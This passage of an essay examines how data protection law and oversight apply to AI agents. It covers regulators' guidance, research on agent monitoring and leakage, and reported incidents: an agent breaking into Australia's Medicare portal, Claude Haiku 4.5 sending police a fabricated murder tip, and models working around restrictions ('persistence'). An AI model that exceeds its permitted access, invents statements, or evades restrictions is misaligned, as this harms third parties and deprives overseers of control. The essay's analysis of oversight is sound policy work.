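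The legal basis is a bigger problem. A contract justifies sending a hotel someone's name and dates, but Article 9, which protects sensitive data, has no exception for contracts. Realistically, the company needs her explicit consent. She clicked a button allowing access to her email when she connected the mailbox, but that is hardly explicit consent to this disclosure, since neither she nor the company knew the assistant would make it.

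The hotel also received more information than it needed. A good human travel agent would have known that "Please put a small fridge in the room" was enough.

The saved diagnosis could do more damage if, in June, the woman asks the assistant to apply for a job that involves driving and it mentions her diabetes in the covering letter. If the company defined its purpose as "helping the user", that would cover the letter, but also almost anything else. If it defined a separate purpose for each task, the assistant would break the rule whenever it reused a fact for the wrong task.

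A careful DPIA could still have prevented much of this, because medical letters in mailboxes are easy to foresee. The company could block messages from clinics, or require the user's approval before the assistant sends health information to anyone. Desk analysis could not establish how often the assistant would disclose a diagnosis, but engineers could estimate this by running 1,000 simulated bookings with a medical letter in each mailbox. If the assistant passed on the diagnosis in 30 of them, a service that books 100,000 trips a month could expect about 3,000 such disclosures a month.

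If an agent asked for permission at every step of a 40-step booking, most people would soon approve the requests without reading them, as they do with website notices. Asking only before sensitive data leave the mailbox might reduce the requests to one or two, provided that the software recognises sensitive data.

### What data protection authorities have said

The ICO published a report on agents in January 2026, presenting it as early thoughts rather than formal guidance. The report includes four scenarios for the next two to five years. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes its main legal point, that "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". According to the firm, the ICO also found that controllers and processors become harder to tell apart when several suppliers contribute to one agent, and that open-ended tasks encourage organisations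 to broaden the purposes for which they process personal data.

The ICO also expects agents to make more decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. According to Inside Privacy, a law blog, the ICO recommends that organisations tell those people about the system, let them contest the decision and provide meaningful human intervention. This advice suits an employer whose agent rejects job applicants, but it does little for the traveller, whose problem is a disclosure rather than a decision.

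Spain's authority, the AEPD, published more detailed guidance a month later. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) is 71 pages long, and the IAPP (2026) describes the AEPD as the first European authority to publish such elaborate guidance on the subject. According to Inside Privacy, the guidance relates the GDPR's duties to the features that distinguish agents from other software, such as planning, memory and the ability to act. The risks it covers include poor control over what data an agent can reach, weak human oversight, and prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email.

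According to Iglesias in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, the AEPD expects the controller to design and document the data flows. A company can do that if, for example, its assistant may contact only 200 approved airlines and hotels. If the assistant may use the whole web, the company can honestly describe the recipients as little more than "any website". The duty to document therefore gives the company a reason to restrict the agent, which may be the duty's most useful effect.

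The Dutch data protection authority issued a public warning on 12 February 2026 against OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and similar systems. Users give OpenClaw full access to their computers, including email and files, and the authority saw major risks of data breaches and account takeovers, according to the trade publication PPC Land. A warning was sensible because people who run such an agent at home for private purposes are normally exempt from the GDPR. In answers to parliament published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the Dutch government also said that a general-purpose model's far-reaching autonomy and ability to interact with other software and hardware could mean it poses systemic risk under the AI Act.

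On 20 July 2026, the French authority, CNIL, published a note with the country's advisory council on AI. CNIL (2026) calls agents a "rupture" in how personal data circulate and says that they strain the GDPR's basic principles, but that those principles remain essential. For example, persistent memory conflicts with limits on how long a controller may keep data. CNIL also observes that the AI Act has no rules specific to agents. This is compatible with the Dutch answer, because the Act can still cover an agent through its rules for high-risk systems or for general-purpose models.

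At EU level, the EDPB (2026) promised joint guidelines with the Commission in 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection law apply together. National authorities have done most of the work on agents so far. They agree that an organisation must always be responsible for what an agent does, but they have said less about which one. When an AI assistant makes a booking, for example, the company that offers the assistant, the firm that supplied its model and the booking site could each claim that one of the others is responsible.

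### What researchers propose

Researchers have mostly looked for ways to make agents easier to trace and to limit what they can see. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed real-time monitoring, logs of what the agent did, and identifiers that show which agent is acting and who is behind it. With an identifier on the message, the hotel in Vienna would know that software had written it and which company to contact about the diagnosis. But a careless or dishonest operator could leave the identifier off.

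In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Noam Kolt starts from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, such as estate agents. A human agent has to stay within the authority the client gave and act loyally. This seems a better test for the trip than consent, because it depends on whether the assistant had authority to reveal the diagnosis, not on what the woman clicked when she signed up. But Kolt argues that the usual ways of keeping human agents honest, such as incentives, supervision and penalties, may work badly on software that acts very fast and for reasons that are hard to interpret. Software also can't pay damages, so legislators or courts would have to decide which company pays.

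*AirGapAgent* (2024), by Eugene Bagdasarian and colleagues, proposes a design based on Nissenbaum's theory that information should follow the norms of its setting. One model receives the user's data and the task, and selects the few facts that the task requires. A second model deals with outsiders and receives only those facts. In tests where an outsider tried to manipulate the agent into revealing more, an ordinary agent's success at protecting the data fell from 94% to 45%, while the divided design protected 97%. Under this design, the part of the assistant that writes to the hotel would never have received the clinic's letter. The design still relies on the first model to pass on the need for a fridge and leave out the diabetes.

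A model's answers to questions about privacy are a poor guide to what it will do. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Yijia Shao and colleagues asked models whether they should share certain information, then compared the answers with what the models did when carrying out a task. The models did much better on the questions. During tasks, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Meta's Llama 3 in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. Those models are now old and newer ones may leak less, but a privacy officer who relies on a supplier's answers to a questionnaire could similarly misjudge how a system will behave.

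### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then entered the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released:

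- 19 June, Australian time: the agent entered the portal;
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after reviewing past activity by its agents;
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare;
- 11 September: the agency's staff found the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived;
- 15 September: they confirmed the weakness in the portal.

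Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it (ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026)).

OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, other personal information or passwords. The potential harm was much greater because Services Australia holds data on about 27.5 million people, according to the ANAO, the national audit office. Privacy professionals took an interest at once. *Comment* (Hall, 2026), an article by a data protection consultant for a healthcare publication, considers the lessons of what it calls a "healthcare breach", although the break-in involved no personal data breach if OpenAI's finding is right.

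The GDPR does not apply to an Australian agency's portal, but its breach rules are a useful comparison. The regulation defines a personal data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. Under Article 33, a controller must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people concerned if the risk is high.

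A rule like this would have done little here, even if the agent had copied patient records. Article 33 puts the duty on the organisation that held the data, which would have been Services Australia. That makes sense when the intruder is a criminal, who won't report the crime. But this intruder's operator knew about the break-in for at least 29 days before it told Services Australia, and Article 33 would not have required it to do so. The 72 hours would have started only when Services Australia found out, in mid-September.

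Deadlines also work only if organisations meet them. Australian law requires notice as soon as practicable when a breach is likely to cause serious harm. Services Australia made 165 such notifications in the seven financial years to June 2025 and sent 117 of them 50 or more days after learning of the incident, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

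Criminal law might also apply, and the government's inquiry was to examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI (Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026)). Unauthorised access offences usually require intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove if no employee wanted the agent to enter the portal. OpenAI had already reported on 21 July that one of its agents compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so it would be harder to call the next such incident unforeseeable. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore discusses the Hugging Face incident in an article on how criminal and privacy law may apply when AI is involved in unauthorised access to data.

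In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee. He said OpenAI's staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical contacts, and in retrospect should have gone directly to government officials (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). The company now promises to report data security incidents immediately. Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, said AI companies asking for new regulation may not know how much existing law already regulates them. She was thinking particularly of cybersecurity rules, which fit the Medicare case better than privacy rules do.

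### A false tip to the police

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of incident on 9 October 2026. During an automated test on 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", claimed to remember someone near the scene, and submitted the form. The tip went to spam, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported.

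Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal data or send anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The model gave the police false information about a killing even though it seems to have obeyed the ban on giving out personal data, the instruction a privacy officer would have been most likely to write. It left the form's name and contact fields empty.

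No GDPR duty fits this case well. The model exposed no records. The murder victim is not a data subject, because the regulation covers only the living, and the invented witness statement did not identify anyone. If the model had accused a neighbour by name, the statement would have been inaccurate personal data, and the neighbour could have demanded its correction. Even then, the statement would not obviously have been a security breach that someone had to report within 72 hours.

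The police took the tip seriously although it did no damage. They objected to a system that presented "fabricated information as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". Detectives lose no time to one false tip in a spam folder, but 500 convincing ones could occupy them for weeks.

Anthropic reported other unintended actions at the same time, several on websites run by US government agencies. In one case, a model submitted forms to a government site when it should have stopped beforehand. In another, a model helping with a statistics project got data from a state agency without paying the required fee. Anthropic called most of these actions a form of "persistence", in which a model works around a restriction instead of stopping. It said the cases had minimal effects and, as far as it knew, involved no customer data.

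| Event | Personal records exposed? | Notice due under a rule like Article 33? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant tells the hotel about the diabetes | Yes | Probably, from the assistant company |
| An agent enters the Medicare portal | No evidence of it | No, if that finding is right |
| A model takes data from a state agency without paying | Not known | Only if the data concerned identifiable people |
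| A model sends forms to a government site | No sign of it | No |
| A model sends police a false tip | No | No |

The invented trip is the clearest breach in the table, but even there the company has a defence. Authorities treat an email to the wrong recipient as a breach, but this message went to the hotel the assistant meant to contact. The company could argue that its security held and that it had instead used the data unlawfully, which it does not have to report. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would also narrow Article 33 by requiring companies to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would give them 96 hours to do so.

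Incident rules for frontier models might not have covered these events either. California's SB 53 requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives its developer, and loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt in Canberra or Philadelphia. In October 2026 the White House ordered AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). A false statement sent through a public form may not count as one, since the police found no sign that anyone had broken into their systems.

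A short deadline also does not speed up detection. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. Meeting a 72-hour deadline would have cut the total delay from 81 days to 75. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to send the email. A 72-hour rule that bound the operator would have cut the total from as many as 83 days to no more than 57. That reduction would have been useful, but in both cases most of the delay came before anyone had noticed anything to report.

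### Logs, limits, owners and the power to stop

Activity logs speed up detection only if someone looks at them. OpenAI found the Medicare incident by going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so it had kept records of what its agents did, but no alarm went off in June. Engineers have to build such alarms. Anthropic says its new software blocked all the cases it described when tested on them. This is encouraging, but the engineers knew those cases in advance, and future cases may be different.

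A privacy office can decide what the logs should contain, who may read them and when to delete them. A complete log of the travel assistant's work would include a copy of the clinic's letter. The log could instead record that the assistant opened a medical document at 14:05 and sent health information to the hotel at 14:09. An investigator could then trace the disclosure without reading the diagnosis.

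Limits on access would have prevented more of these events than any rule about notice. Before the police tip, Anthropic had instructed the model to avoid five kinds of action, but not the kind that led to the tip. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes it impossible for a model to send a form to anyone, even if its instructions don't prohibit it.

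Privacy staff are good at deciding who needs which data. They could specify that the travel assistant may read booking confirmations but not letters from clinics, and may send a hotel only a name, dates and room requests. Engineers then have to enforce this outside the model, for example with a filter on the mailbox, and check that the agent can't get around it. Limits also make the assistant less useful, because the woman bought it to save herself trouble, and it saves her less if it can't find her passport number.

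Naming an owner for each agent, as the HEW committee proposed for record systems in 1973, is mostly administrative work that privacy offices can do well. An office that keeps records of processing could add a line for each agent, listing its owner, its tools and accounts, and the person to call when something goes wrong, and could keep a list of whom to notify outside the organisation. Privacy officers report incidents to governments as part of their job, and one might have advised OpenAI's engineers against reporting a break-in at a national health agency to an inbox for public tips.

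The owner also needs the power to stop the agent. Engineers have to build a switch that does more than close a chat window. If the travel assistant has started other agents or left a booking request running with another company, someone has to stop those too and cancel the assistant's access to the mailbox and the card. The privacy office can help decide in advance who may use the switch and on what grounds, so that nobody has to find a director in the middle of the night. Stopping the assistant would still leave the hotel with the diagnosis, and OpenAI could not have used a switch in June for a break-in it recorded in August.

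This division follows Troester-Falk's advice that privacy officers pass technical work to the people responsible for it, and small organisations have the same difficulty applying it. A clinic with one part-time privacy officer and no engineers cannot build alarms or test filters, but it can buy an agent with narrow permissions, give it a separate mailbox with only appointment requests, or decide not to connect the agent to patients' letters.
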